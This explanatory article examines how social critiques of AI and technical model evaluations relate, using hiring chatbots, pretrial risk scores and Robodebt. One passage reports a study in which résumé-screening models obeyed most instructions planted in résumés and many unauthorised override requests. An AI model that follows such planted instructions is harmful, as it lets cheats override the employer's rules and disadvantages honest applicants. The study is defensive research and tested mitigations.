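# How social-harm critiques of AI relate to technical analyses of models

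## Two kinds of analysis of AI

Social-harm critique and technical analysis are two ways of studying artificial intelligence (AI). A social-harm critique explains harm by how AI changes relations of work, authority, dependence or knowledge between people, for example between an employer and a job applicant or between a state and a citizen. A technical analysis studies a model, the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. Researchers may test how the model behaves (evaluation) or examine the computation inside it (interpretability).

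Both kinds of analysis often deal with the same product. A chatbot that screens job applicants is an ordinary example.

### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Many employers receive more applications than their staff can read, and some now use a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from text and produces text, for the first reading. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, built an LLM interviewer that revises its estimates of the traits in the employer's scoring rubric as each applicant answers its questions. In simulated interviews, the estimates moved towards the ability levels that the researchers had assigned to their invented applicants. Real applicants, who may be nervous or may exaggerate, could be harder to assess.

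*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the question of whether such a tool picks the right people into two parts. Criterion validity requires that relevant qualifications change the decision, and discriminant validity requires that irrelevant facts, such as a name or a hobby, do not. Nobody knows the true ranking of real applicants, and past hiring decisions contain errors and prejudices, so the study uses synthetic résumés. The researchers started from 186 published job descriptions and generated résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of these qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. The model under test compares two résumés and either picks one or abstains. Its criterion validity is the share of unequal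 pairs in which it picks the better candidate.

The test covered nine models, the newest from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.96. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 when the two candidates differed by a single qualification, which may well be all that separates people competing for a good job. Low scores came mostly from abstentions, which made up 93% of the median model's errors, and seldom from preferring the weaker candidate. Abstaining is correct when the candidates are equally qualified, and most models scored below 0.9 in those cases. Criterion validity fell by a further 0.09 on average with real, anonymised résumés. Castleman and colleagues regard a high score as necessary for valid hiring but insufficient to establish it.

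Interpretability researchers look inside a model for what produced its decision. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and high-level concepts often correspond to consistent directions in the space of those numbers. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) builds on this observation. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a search for the direction that corresponds to expertise. The researchers paired each résumé with one from an unrelated profession, presented both with the same job description, and used these pairs to derive a direction for hiring. Pushing a model's activations along or against an expertise direction changed its hiring rate, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. They also found that behavioural tests often underestimate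 the distinctions between groups that a model encodes, so a model can make even-handed decisions while still treating groups differently internally. Training can also change how a model encodes these distinctions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces models' treatment of disabled candidates to such a change.

A critic of workplace power starts with the people involved, and asks who wrote the rubric, whether anyone who does the job had a say in it, what a rejected applicant can find out about the reasons, and to whom she can object. If many employers rent the same model, the critic also asks how many of them will reject her for the same mistake. Even a perfect score on both kinds of validity would leave these questions open, because the answers depend on contracts, employment law and office habits. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023,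 the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that goals such as safety require both deep technical work and an equally firm understanding of incentives and power relations. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records his argument and that of another speaker, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, who wanted safety frameworks to account for exploitation, including AI developers' use of cheap labour in the Global South. On Png's view, the critic's inquiry extends to these workers as well.

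Sometimes the same design choice interests both technical evaluators and social critics. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) examines who can change a screening tool's decisions. In its design, a recruiter may ask for an assessment, a designated administrator may also waive a requirement, and the applicant's text counts as evidence with no authority over the rules. Without clear markings of these roles, the models complied with about 65% of override requests from insiders who lacked permission and about 96% of instructions planted in résumés. Making permissions explicit and separating résumé text from instructions could cut those rates to 1% and below 6%, respectively. An evaluator will see this as a security result. A critic can read the same permissions as describing a relation in which the employer may change the rules and the applicant may only submit to them. Better enforcement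 protects honest applicants from cheats, but it also strengthens that relation.

### Terms

The figures from Roy and colleagues show why it matters what "the AI" refers to. When they changed the instructions and markings around the models, compliance with illegitimate requests fell sharply. They therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system. The table defines the basic terms, using the chatbot as the example.

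| Term | Meaning | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which turns inputs into outputs | The LLM that reads an answer and produces a score |
| AI system | A model together with the software, tools, instructions and safeguards around it | The LLM with its rubric, prompts, log-in and permissions |
| Sociotechnical system | An AI system together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it acts | The chatbot with the recruiters, the applicants, the vendor's contract and employment law |
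| Capability | What a model or AI system can do under stated test conditions | Picking the better of two résumés that differ by one qualification |
| Failure | A departure of a component from its specification | The chatbot obeys an instruction hidden in a résumé |
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm | Recruiters have stopped reading the applications that the chatbot ranks low |
| Harm | A setback to the interests or standing of a person or group | A qualified applicant loses a job, or has nobody to whom she can object |
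| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity, for a stated setting | The chance that one hospital's tool rejects qualified nurses, together with what rejection costs them |

An AI system's provider is the organisation that supplies it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. In hiring, the deployer is usually the employer.

Engineers have procedures for moving from one of these terms to the next. Shalaleh Rismani, of the research institute Mila, presented one, System Theoretic Process Analysis, at the Stanford workshop. The analyst first lists the harms and losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out scenarios in which they lead to a loss. As Valenzuela and Harding note, the method depends on the analyst already knowing which losses matter and having some control over the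 system. If nobody lists "no way to object" as a harm, the procedure will not reveal it. A critic could help an engineer with at least the first step.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Public debate usually divides the analysis of AI into "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to philosophical work on human extinction by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a technical agenda that followed in 2016. In their account, ethics research grew from critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and concentrates on harms that people already suffer. Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from present injustice. Safety researchers on the engineering side object that calls for justice or inclusion often contain nothing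 specific enough to build.

The division between social-harm critique and technical analysis is a poor match for the division between ethics and safety. Much ethics research consists of measurement and mathematics. Fairness metrics, for example, are formulas. For one such metric, Castleman and colleagues make a model choose between equally qualified candidates from two groups and count how often it picks each group, which should be about half the time. Safety research also includes work on governance and on society at large. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) lists systemic risks alongside misuse and malfunctions.

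In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would drop the boundary between the fields. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on biased hiring tools qualifies on the same terms as work on bioterrorism. They reject two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, but the field's central technical topics, such as interpretability, concern present systems and harms of every size. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The other definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude the philosophical question of whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, a question safety researchers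 have long treated as central.

Their practical argument is weaker. They reason that a research community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction will prevent more harm than one that adds some other restriction. This is nearly true by definition, and it helps only if funders can compare a measurable bias in hiring with a small chance of catastrophe on one scale, which the two philosophers do not supply. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose out by saying that it would keep its priority wherever it had more merit, but judging that requires the same comparison.

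Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety research may exclude part of a critique of workplace power. They count private concentration of power among the field's topics, but they place much work on power and legitimacy outside it because people do not naturally frame these questions as being about reducing harm. Safety research, in their account, assumes that some outcome is harmful and that one can measure whether it occurs. A study of how often a hiring chatbot rejects qualified applicants meets both conditions, but an inquiry into whether an employer has any right to leave the decision to a chatbot does not. If loss of standing counts as a harm, however, part of that inquiry would also be safety research.

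### How often the two literatures meet

Two teams have measured how separate ethics and safety research are. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then had an LLM discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with keywords from both as mixed. They then labeled authors based on their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same community.

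In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The LLM filter corrected many of these errors, and each of two human annotators agreed with it on more than 90% of 120 sampled decisions. The headline figure of 83.1% should be read with more caution. Roytburg and Miller also report rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which combine to exactly 83.1% if one ignores every tie that involves a mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which contains only people with at least two papers, so the headline figure seems to describe the other half, whose papers all fell on one side. Separation among them is large, since random pairing would keep only about half of the ties within a community. The gap is smaller when measured by reach, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected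 within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% after a random shuffle of the labels. The study also leaves out journals and preprints, and people can read one another's work without writing together.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzes the content of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 come from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and 1,780 are safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An LLM scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how far it deals with the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it joins the concerns of both fields in one framework). High and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

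| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Direct attempts to discredit the other side |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | No substantive treatment of the other side |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Both agendas side by side, with the tensions between them untouched |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Open disagreement, with a search for problems to work on together |

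Of the papers with a full text available, 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% versus 0.34%), while safety papers more often take up ethical concerns without arguing about them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the LLM's scores by hand on 272 papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at first a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the LLM's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but made these figures less independent than the earlier ones. Only 100 of the 272 papers came at random from the disengaged papers, so the LLM may have missed some engagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe disengagement as a deliberate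 refusal, which the scores cannot establish. A paper on a narrow point of network design gets the same low scores simply because ethics never came up.

Both teams sorted papers by field, so a paper on fairness metrics counts as ethics even if it is highly technical. Neither team directly measured the distance between social-harm critique and technical analysis, but one result from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh comes close. Papers that deal with the other field, in whichever mode, focus more on values and governance and tend to leave out engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness against adversarial inputs, which are crafted to mislead a model, whereas about 20% of disengaged papers did. The numbers are small, but researchers who work across the two fields seem to do little technical analysis.

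How the two analyses relate raises two questions that counts of papers cannot settle. The first is whether an evaluator who scores a hiring chatbot and a critic who asks what it does to applicants are studying the same thing. The second is which analysis is relevant to estimating a risk, explaining a harm or deciding who is responsible for it.

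## What a level is, and whether both analyses have the same object

People often reconcile a technical evaluation of a hiring chatbot with a critique of workplace power by saying the evaluator and the critic work at different levels. Whether the two study the same thing depends on what "level" means, and writers on AI use the word in at least three senses.

### Three senses of "level"

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of levels for analyzing anything that processes information. At his computational level, analysts ask what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, they ask which representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. At the implementation level, they ask how physical parts carry out the steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition, since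 shoppers expect the same total whatever the order of the items. Its algorithm might add the digits from right to left, and either gears or a chip could carry out those steps.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. Their computational level starts from the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They predict from this that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. At the algorithmic level, researchers infer a model's representations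 from its systematic errors and from the things it treats as similar. At the implementation level, they study artificial neurons and activations. The researchers who searched hiring models for a direction of expertise worked at this level.

Marr's three levels are three kinds of question about the same object, in this case the model. A critique of workplace power also covers recruiters, contracts and applicants, so it has a different object and is not a fourth level. The critic could instead apply Marr's levels to the personnel department, asking what problem it solves, by what procedure, and with which staff and software. The chatbot would then be part of the department's implementation level.

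Some researchers have extended Marr's levels of analysis to include a system's surroundings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, splits the implementation level into three, one of which covers how an organism is coupled to its environment. The computational level can also include a social goal. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of language, whose purpose some researchers take to be communication with others. Both analyses still centre on one organism or one language processor. Neither extension was meant to cover an employer's authority over an applicant, which is a relation between two parties.

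In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi uses "level" to mean a choice of what to observe. He defines an observable as a variable with a stated set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables. The system's behaviour at that level is a rule for which combinations of values can occur. For example, any of the four traffic lights at a crossing can be green, but the rule excludes all four being green at once.

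Levels in Floridi's sense need not form a hierarchy. A wine taster records acidity and colour, while a buyer records region, vintage and price, and neither works at a higher level than the other. Similarly, the evaluator of a hiring chatbot records which of two résumés is stronger and which one the model picks, while the critic records who may change the rubric and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Floridi does not require an observable to be numerical or to come from measurement, so whether an applicant can appeal is as valid an observable as an accuracy score.

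His chess example shows how much a choice of observables can hide. To an observer who sees only which column each piece is in, captures seem random and a rook moving along its column appears to stand still. A second observer, who sees only the rows, is similarly misled. Together they can reconstruct the game, because column and row fix the position of every piece. Nobody has shown that an evaluator's and a critic's observations of a hiring tool combine into a complete picture in the same way, and both could miss, for example, that the recruiters ignore the scores.

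A level can also be a level of composition. A model is part of an AI system, the system is part of an organisation, and the organisation is part of a labour market. Each step up adds things to the description. Floridi thinks the view that reality itself comes in layers is probably untenable, but a chatbot can be part of a personnel department's equipment whether or not that view is true. Social-harm critique covers a larger whole than technical analysis, which is a difference in composition, and it records different features, which is a difference in abstraction. Most confusion about "the social level" comes from treating these as differences between Marr's levels.

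### One system under two descriptions

The argument for a common object starts with two hospitals whose hiring chatbots and settings are alike in every respect. The settings include what recruiters do with the chatbot's scores, what the vendor's contract allows, how courts enforce employment law, and how applicants react. The two hospitals could not then differ in whether a rejected nurse has anyone to object to. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, which means that higher-level facts cannot differ unless some lower-level facts differ too. If this holds, the social and technical descriptions can both be true of one arrangement, as a gas has a temperature and also consists of moving molecules.

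The argument depends heavily on the words "and its setting". The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) leave nearly all of the critic's questions unanswered, and an evaluator usually has only the weights and outputs. A sceptic may also object that a setting made of contracts and courts already contains social facts, so the argument derives social facts from other social facts. To reply, a defender would have to redescribe the contract in terms of what particular people say, remember and would do, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The two analyses are still compatible, though, as long as the critic's facts depend on what people and machines do.

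Compatible descriptions can still contain mistakes. If a vendor reports that its tool recommends men and women equally often and a critic reports that the hospital hires far more men, both may be right, because the hospital's hires can differ from the tool's recommendations. If the critic says that the tool itself ranks women lower and a sound test finds that it does not, the critic is wrong, and appealing to a difference in levels does not make the claim true.

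### Why the model-level explanation is not always the better one

Multiple realisability is the main argument for treating the critic's account of a rejection as a real explanation, and not just a rough summary of what happens inside the model that computes the score. It means that one higher-level property can rest on many different lower-level arrangements. Money can be coins, notes or entries in a database. Similarly, an employer can reject people without appeal by using a language model, a scoring sheet or a clerk. A full account of the model's circuits would explain one rejection in great detail but leave out what that rejection has in common with the clerk's.

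The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit turned this point into an account of explanation. In their example, someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. The detailed cause is that a particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. If that molecule had missed, another would have done the same. The water's temperature made it practically certain that some molecule would break a bond, though the temperature did not itself strike the glass. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. The detailed explanation describes the actual process, and the program explanation adds that many other detailed processes would have had the same outcome.

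In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer receives 5,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people, and has decided to interview 50 and hear no appeals. At least 150 qualified applicants will be rejected without recourse, even if the model ranks applicants perfectly. The employer's rule guarantees that minimum, but the model determines which qualified applicants are rejected, so an applicant who asks why an equally qualified person got an interview and she didn't needs a model-level explanation.

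Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, gives a causal version of the same idea. She uses an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Jason is poor and depends on the first bus of the day to reach his factory job, which starts at six in the morning. The city cuts the route, he cannot get to work on time, and he loses his job. His wishes and habits explain little, since he wanted to be there. On Ross's account, social structure explains an outcome when it acts as a constraint, a cause that limits what other causes can bring about. If the bus had been running and Jason had chosen not to take it, his choice would explain why he lost his job.

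Haslanger also held that such explanations work by placing an individual within a larger whole, but Ross disagrees on this point. Jason belongs to a family and a church community too, and neither explains why he lost his job. To test whether one thing causes another, a researcher also has to change the first without directly changing the second, which is hard when one is part of the other. The same criticism applies to AI, where saying that a model is "embedded" in an organisation does not by itself explain any harm. A critic has to name the constraint, such as the limit of 50 interviews, and show that changing it changes the outcome.

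Bliss and Fernández (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that program explanation secures the independence of only a limited range of explanations in the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics). Critics also commonly object that a property which merely programs for an effect does no causal work, because the molecules do it all. This objection has less force against an interview limit than against temperature or mental states, since a manager sets the limit and can raise it. Multiple realisability also has to be shown case by case. A clerk can reject people without appeal but cannot hold 5,000 interviews overnight, so any harm that depends on interviewing at that rate will need a capable model.

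### Replacing the model, replacing the institution

An analyst can test how much a harm depends on the model and how much on the institution by putting one model into two institutions, then two models into one institution, and observing which harms change.

Studies of older technology come close to meeting the first half of the test. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that engineers in France had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. The paper also cites the sociologist Steve Barley, who observed two otherwise identical hospitals as CT scanners arrived. Radiologists and technicians there were already struggling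 over power, and inspecting the scanner would not have revealed that each side used it to press its claim to run the machine or interpret its results.

Pretrial detention illustrates both halves of the test. In many American courts, judges see a risk score from a predictive tool when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Selbst and colleagues point out that judges follow such scores inconsistently, so a guarantee that the tool treats racial groups alike may not hold for the court's decisions. The table below uses invented figures for two courts. Court X follows every recommendation. Court Y does too, except that its judges release half of the people in group 2 for whom the tool recommends detention. Each cell gives the share of group 1 and of group 2 jailed.

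| | Court X | Court Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A recommends detaining 20% of each group | 20% and 20% | 20% and 10% |
| Tool B recommends detaining 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 | 20% and 30% | 20% and 15% |

Tool A passes a test of equal treatment and Tool B fails it. In Court Y, however, Tool A leads to a gap of 10 percentage points and Tool B to a gap of only 5, so a court that replaced Tool B with Tool A because of the test would double its disparity. No one can say what share of the gap is due to the tool, either. Starting from Tool A in Court X, changing only the tool adds 10 points and changing only the court adds 10 points, but changing both adds 5.

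Suppose further that Court X lets defendants see and dispute their scores and Court Y does not. The harm of being unable to dispute a score is the same in both rows of the table and changes only between the columns. Hiring tools show the same pattern. The models that Castleman and colleagues tested differed widely on close pairs of candidates, so an employer who changes models may well change who gets an interview, but changing models would not give a rejected applicant anyone to appeal to.

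The replacement test assumes that an institution stays the same when it receives a new tool, but institutions often change. Judges may defer to a score because it looks more rigorous than a probation officer's opinion, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence on their work. They may also use scores differently after several years than in the first month. A careful replacement test therefore has to run long enough for people to adjust, and it should include a condition with no tool.

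### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an automated system can do without a learned model. The Department of Human Services built it to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry written by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's income evenly over a period.

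Invented figures can illustrate the error. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, which is A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she is treated as earning A$1,000 in each. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight for someone with no income and A$200 for someone with A$1,000. She correctly received A$600, but averaging reduces her entitlement to A$200, so she appears to owe A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, when she owes nothing.

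The division is correct, but its result is useless for this purpose because her entitlement depends on when she earned the money, which the result leaves out. Another person might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, concealed it, and claimed the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights. That person really would owe A$5,200. The two people's annual totals are identical, so the department was in the position of Floridi's chess observer who sees only the columns.

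A tester could have found this flaw with a single example. Technical analysis of the formula explains why a given debt was false, but not why the scheme grew so large or lasted so long. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), records 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the scheme at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for the inquiry, puts the number of people at about 433,000, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. About 381,000 of them faced demands to repay a total of almost A$752 million, often from private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report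 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it uses a wider definition. Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

The formula could not have done this without many failures by the institution. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the department's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Markers on file that should have excluded vulnerable people from the scheme, or brought them more help, often lapsed. Debt collectors had an incentive to mention the enforcement measures that might follow if people did not pay. A tribunal struck down income averaging in many individual cases, but the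 department kept using it. The catalogue summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" entered a government scheme, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public.

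If clerks with pencils had replaced the software, they could have divided by 26 and produced the same false debts, though more slowly and so probably fewer of them. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that algorithms that look for overpayments were not new in Australia either. A learned model that guessed in which fortnights people had worked might get more cases right, but everyone it got wrong would still have to disprove a debt. If the department had instead treated a mismatch as a reason to ask the employer for payslips, averaging would have led to an inquiry rather than a debt.

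The calculation mattered as well as the institution. If it had used each person's true fortnightly income, the same harsh department would have raised very few false debts. Changing either the institution or the calculation would have prevented most of the injustice, so the case doesn't give either kind of analysis priority in general. It also shows that harm from automated decisions need not originate in something a model has learned.

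### The abstraction traps, and a modeller's reply

Selbst and colleagues argue that computer scientists are mistaken to call a model fair, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a technical tool is only part of such a system. Safety engineers make a similar point about safety. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they leave the social context out of their abstractions. The last column of the table lists replies that a modeller could give, several of which draw on remedies that Selbst and colleagues suggest.

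| Trap | What the researcher overlooks | Example | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who turn outputs into outcomes | Judges follow risk scores only some of the time | Collect the judges' decisions and model them as well |
| Portability | Differences between one setting and another | Concerns about fairness vary between court districts | Reuse the code, but test it again in each district |
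| Formalism | The parts of fairness that no formula captures | Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, with the same outcome | Use the formula to find suspicious patterns and leave the verdict to a court |
| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour once the tool arrives | Sentencing may drift towards preventing reoffending, because that is what the score measures | Compare decisions before and after the introduction |
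| Solutionism | The possibility that no tool is best | People disagree too deeply about what would be fair for any model to settle it | Include "no tool" among the options |

The replies work well against the framing, portability and ripple-effect traps, which are complaints about missing variables, but less well against the formalism trap. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates across racial groups. Northpointe, its maker, answered that the score was equally accurate for each group. A proof can show that two such standards conflict, but the choice between them depends on how much harm each error does and who bears it. When an employer screens résumés, wrongly passing someone adds a little work at the interview stage, while wrongly rejecting someone ends their application. Before a trial, wrongly classing someone as dangerous keeps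 them in jail. A modeller can weight these errors, but somebody still needs the authority to set the weights.

Modellers can fairly object that every analysis, including the critic's, leaves something out. Selbst and colleagues concede that a frame wide enough for everyone who interacts with a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they recommend that the boundary include at least one technical and one social element. Weerts, in *Science and Technology Studies*, passes on similar advice to machine-learning practitioners, which is to include all relevant components and actors and not to assume that fair components make a fair whole. Neither rule specifies where to stop. A study of Robodebt that covered the formula and the welfare recipients would include a social element but still omit the debt collectors and the disregarded tribunal. Replacement suggests a better rule, which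 is to include whatever changes the harm when varied.

The claim that it is a category error to call a tool fair is also stronger than the examples support. If a tool scores one group at random, a court that uses it will find it much harder to be fair, whatever the judges do. "Fair" may be the wrong word for a tool without that defect, but the defect is in the tool, and a technical evaluator is the right person to look for it.

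### Social choices inside the model

Critics object to treating the model as a fixed component that institutions adopt, as this discussion has so far, because social choices shape the model itself. Developers choose the training data, pay raters to judge which answers are better, and decide what the model should optimise. Ku and colleagues base their computational level on an objective that humans define. Even GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 stems from how often people write it. Social choices also shape much simpler tools. Selbst and colleagues observe that police officers, prosecutors and judges all bring bias into the data that a risk score learns from. They also ask whether "failure to appear" in court, which many of these tools predict, is in practice a proxy for being poor.

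The objection is right about causes, but it does not undermine the compatibility argument. Two copies of a model with the same weights and settings behave alike, whatever their histories, so an evaluator can measure their behaviour without knowing who rated what. Explaining why the model behaves as it does, or planning how to change the next one, requires knowing the history. The hiring study combined both kinds of inquiry by measuring how models treated disabled candidates and tracing that treatment to a change during training.

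The replacement test is more vulnerable. If an employer swaps one vendor's model for another's and the same applicants lose out, the models could still be the cause rather than the employer's rules, because both vendors may have trained on much the same text and given their raters much the same instructions. The boundary between institution and component also blurs over time when an employer's past decisions become training data for its next model. An analyst can reduce both problems by including a model with a different training history, or a plain checklist, among the replacements.

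### Whether "AI" names one thing

A more radical objection is that the two analyses cannot share an object called AI because there is no such object. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how AI came to count as a single thing even among people who otherwise disagree about it. She argues that AI's apparent stability encourages further investment in the techniques that go by that name, and that controversy about AI helps maintain this stability. Critics who warn against "AI" without questioning the term may therefore strengthen what they oppose. Suchman does not deny that the techniques exist, but she wants closer attention to where particular ones operate, whose politics they serve and what effects they have.

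Other writers support parts of this. Bender (2026) describes AI research as a collection of separate tasks, such as image processing, planning and theorem proving, each with its own conferences and journals. This describes the field's organisation better than its current products, since one large model now handles many of these tasks. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, treat AI as a political concept that mobilises people, and examine how influential technology commentators use it in public.

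Suchman's argument counts equally against claims such as "AI deskills workers" and "AI can reason". It counts much less against the claim that an evaluator and a critic may both study one hospital's chatbot, with a known model, instructions and recruiters, during the same months, because that claim doesn't depend on a general object called AI. The claim still requires more care than either side usually takes. An evaluator who tests the bare model through the vendor's interface and a critic who interviews applicants at the hospital may be studying different configurations with the same product name. The override requests in the tests by Roy and colleagues showed that the difference can be large.

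Robodebt is a good example of what the general term conceals. The scheme consisted of a division by 26, a policy of treating the result as a debt, and many letters. None of these is an AI system, although the name suggests a robot and Field's article discusses the scheme under the heading "The failure of machines".

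## Social relations and relational harm

Robodebt produced false debts and left welfare recipients to disprove the department's claims about wages they had earned years earlier. Placing this burden on recipients changed their social relation with the department. A social relation is a standing arrangement between two parties that determines what each may decide, how much each needs the other, and what either can do about a decision it dislikes. It persists even when nobody is using it, just as a tenant can be at her landlord's mercy in a month when he does nothing.

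### Discretion, bargaining power and recourse

AI reorganises a social relation when its introduction changes a party's discretion, bargaining power or recourse. Discretion is what a party may decide without anyone else's consent. Bargaining power depends largely on what each side would lose if the other walked away. Recourse is the weaker party's means of getting a reason, a correction or a second decision. A critic should be able to say which of these has changed, for whom and in which direction, none of which is specified in a claim such as "AI dehumanises work".

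| Relation | Who may gain discretion | Who may lose, and what | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and worker | The employer, over tasks, pace and shifts | Workers lose bargaining power if a newcomer can soon do the job, and recourse if no supervisor can change a decision | Shorter training, a smaller pay premium for experience, fewer decisions changed after a complaint |
| State and citizen | The agency that writes the rule | Citizens lose recourse if they must disprove the computer's result | Citizens supply the evidence more often and wait longer for an official who can overrule the result |
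| Expert and layperson | The layperson, who can get a second opinion, and the provider, which shapes the model's answers | Experts lose authority, and laypeople lose recourse if nobody is liable for bad advice | Clients challenge experts more often and turn out to be right more often, while some bad advice has no liable author |

Discretion can also move within an organisation. When an agency automates a decision, the official at the counter may lose as much discretion as the citizen does, while the people who write the rules gain it. AI does not always favour the stronger party, either. A patient who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot depends less on her doctor, although she now depends on a company that has no medical licence.

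A harm can have a social cause without being relational. If a hospital's hiring rules keep a qualified nurse from getting a job, she loses income, and the critic can explain why. If she gets the job but works under decisions that nobody will explain or reconsider, any harm is in her relation to the hospital.

### Machinery and its owners

The idea that a machine can change who depends on whom is much older than AI. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx described how a craftsman's skill passed to the machine along with his tool. Since the engine set the pace, a mill owner could replace one worker with another without stopping production. Marx quotes employers who told their workers that anyone could learn the job in six months. Several European towns banned an earlier machine, the ribbon loom, which let an inexperienced boy do the weaving by moving a rod back and forth. Its improved form produced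 40 to 50 pieces at once.

Marx distinguished machinery from its use by capital, drawing on two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the system. In one, workers cooperate in tending a set of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton, and the workers are organs that serve it. Marx thought the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fitted its use by capital. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital" and to direct their attacks at the latter.

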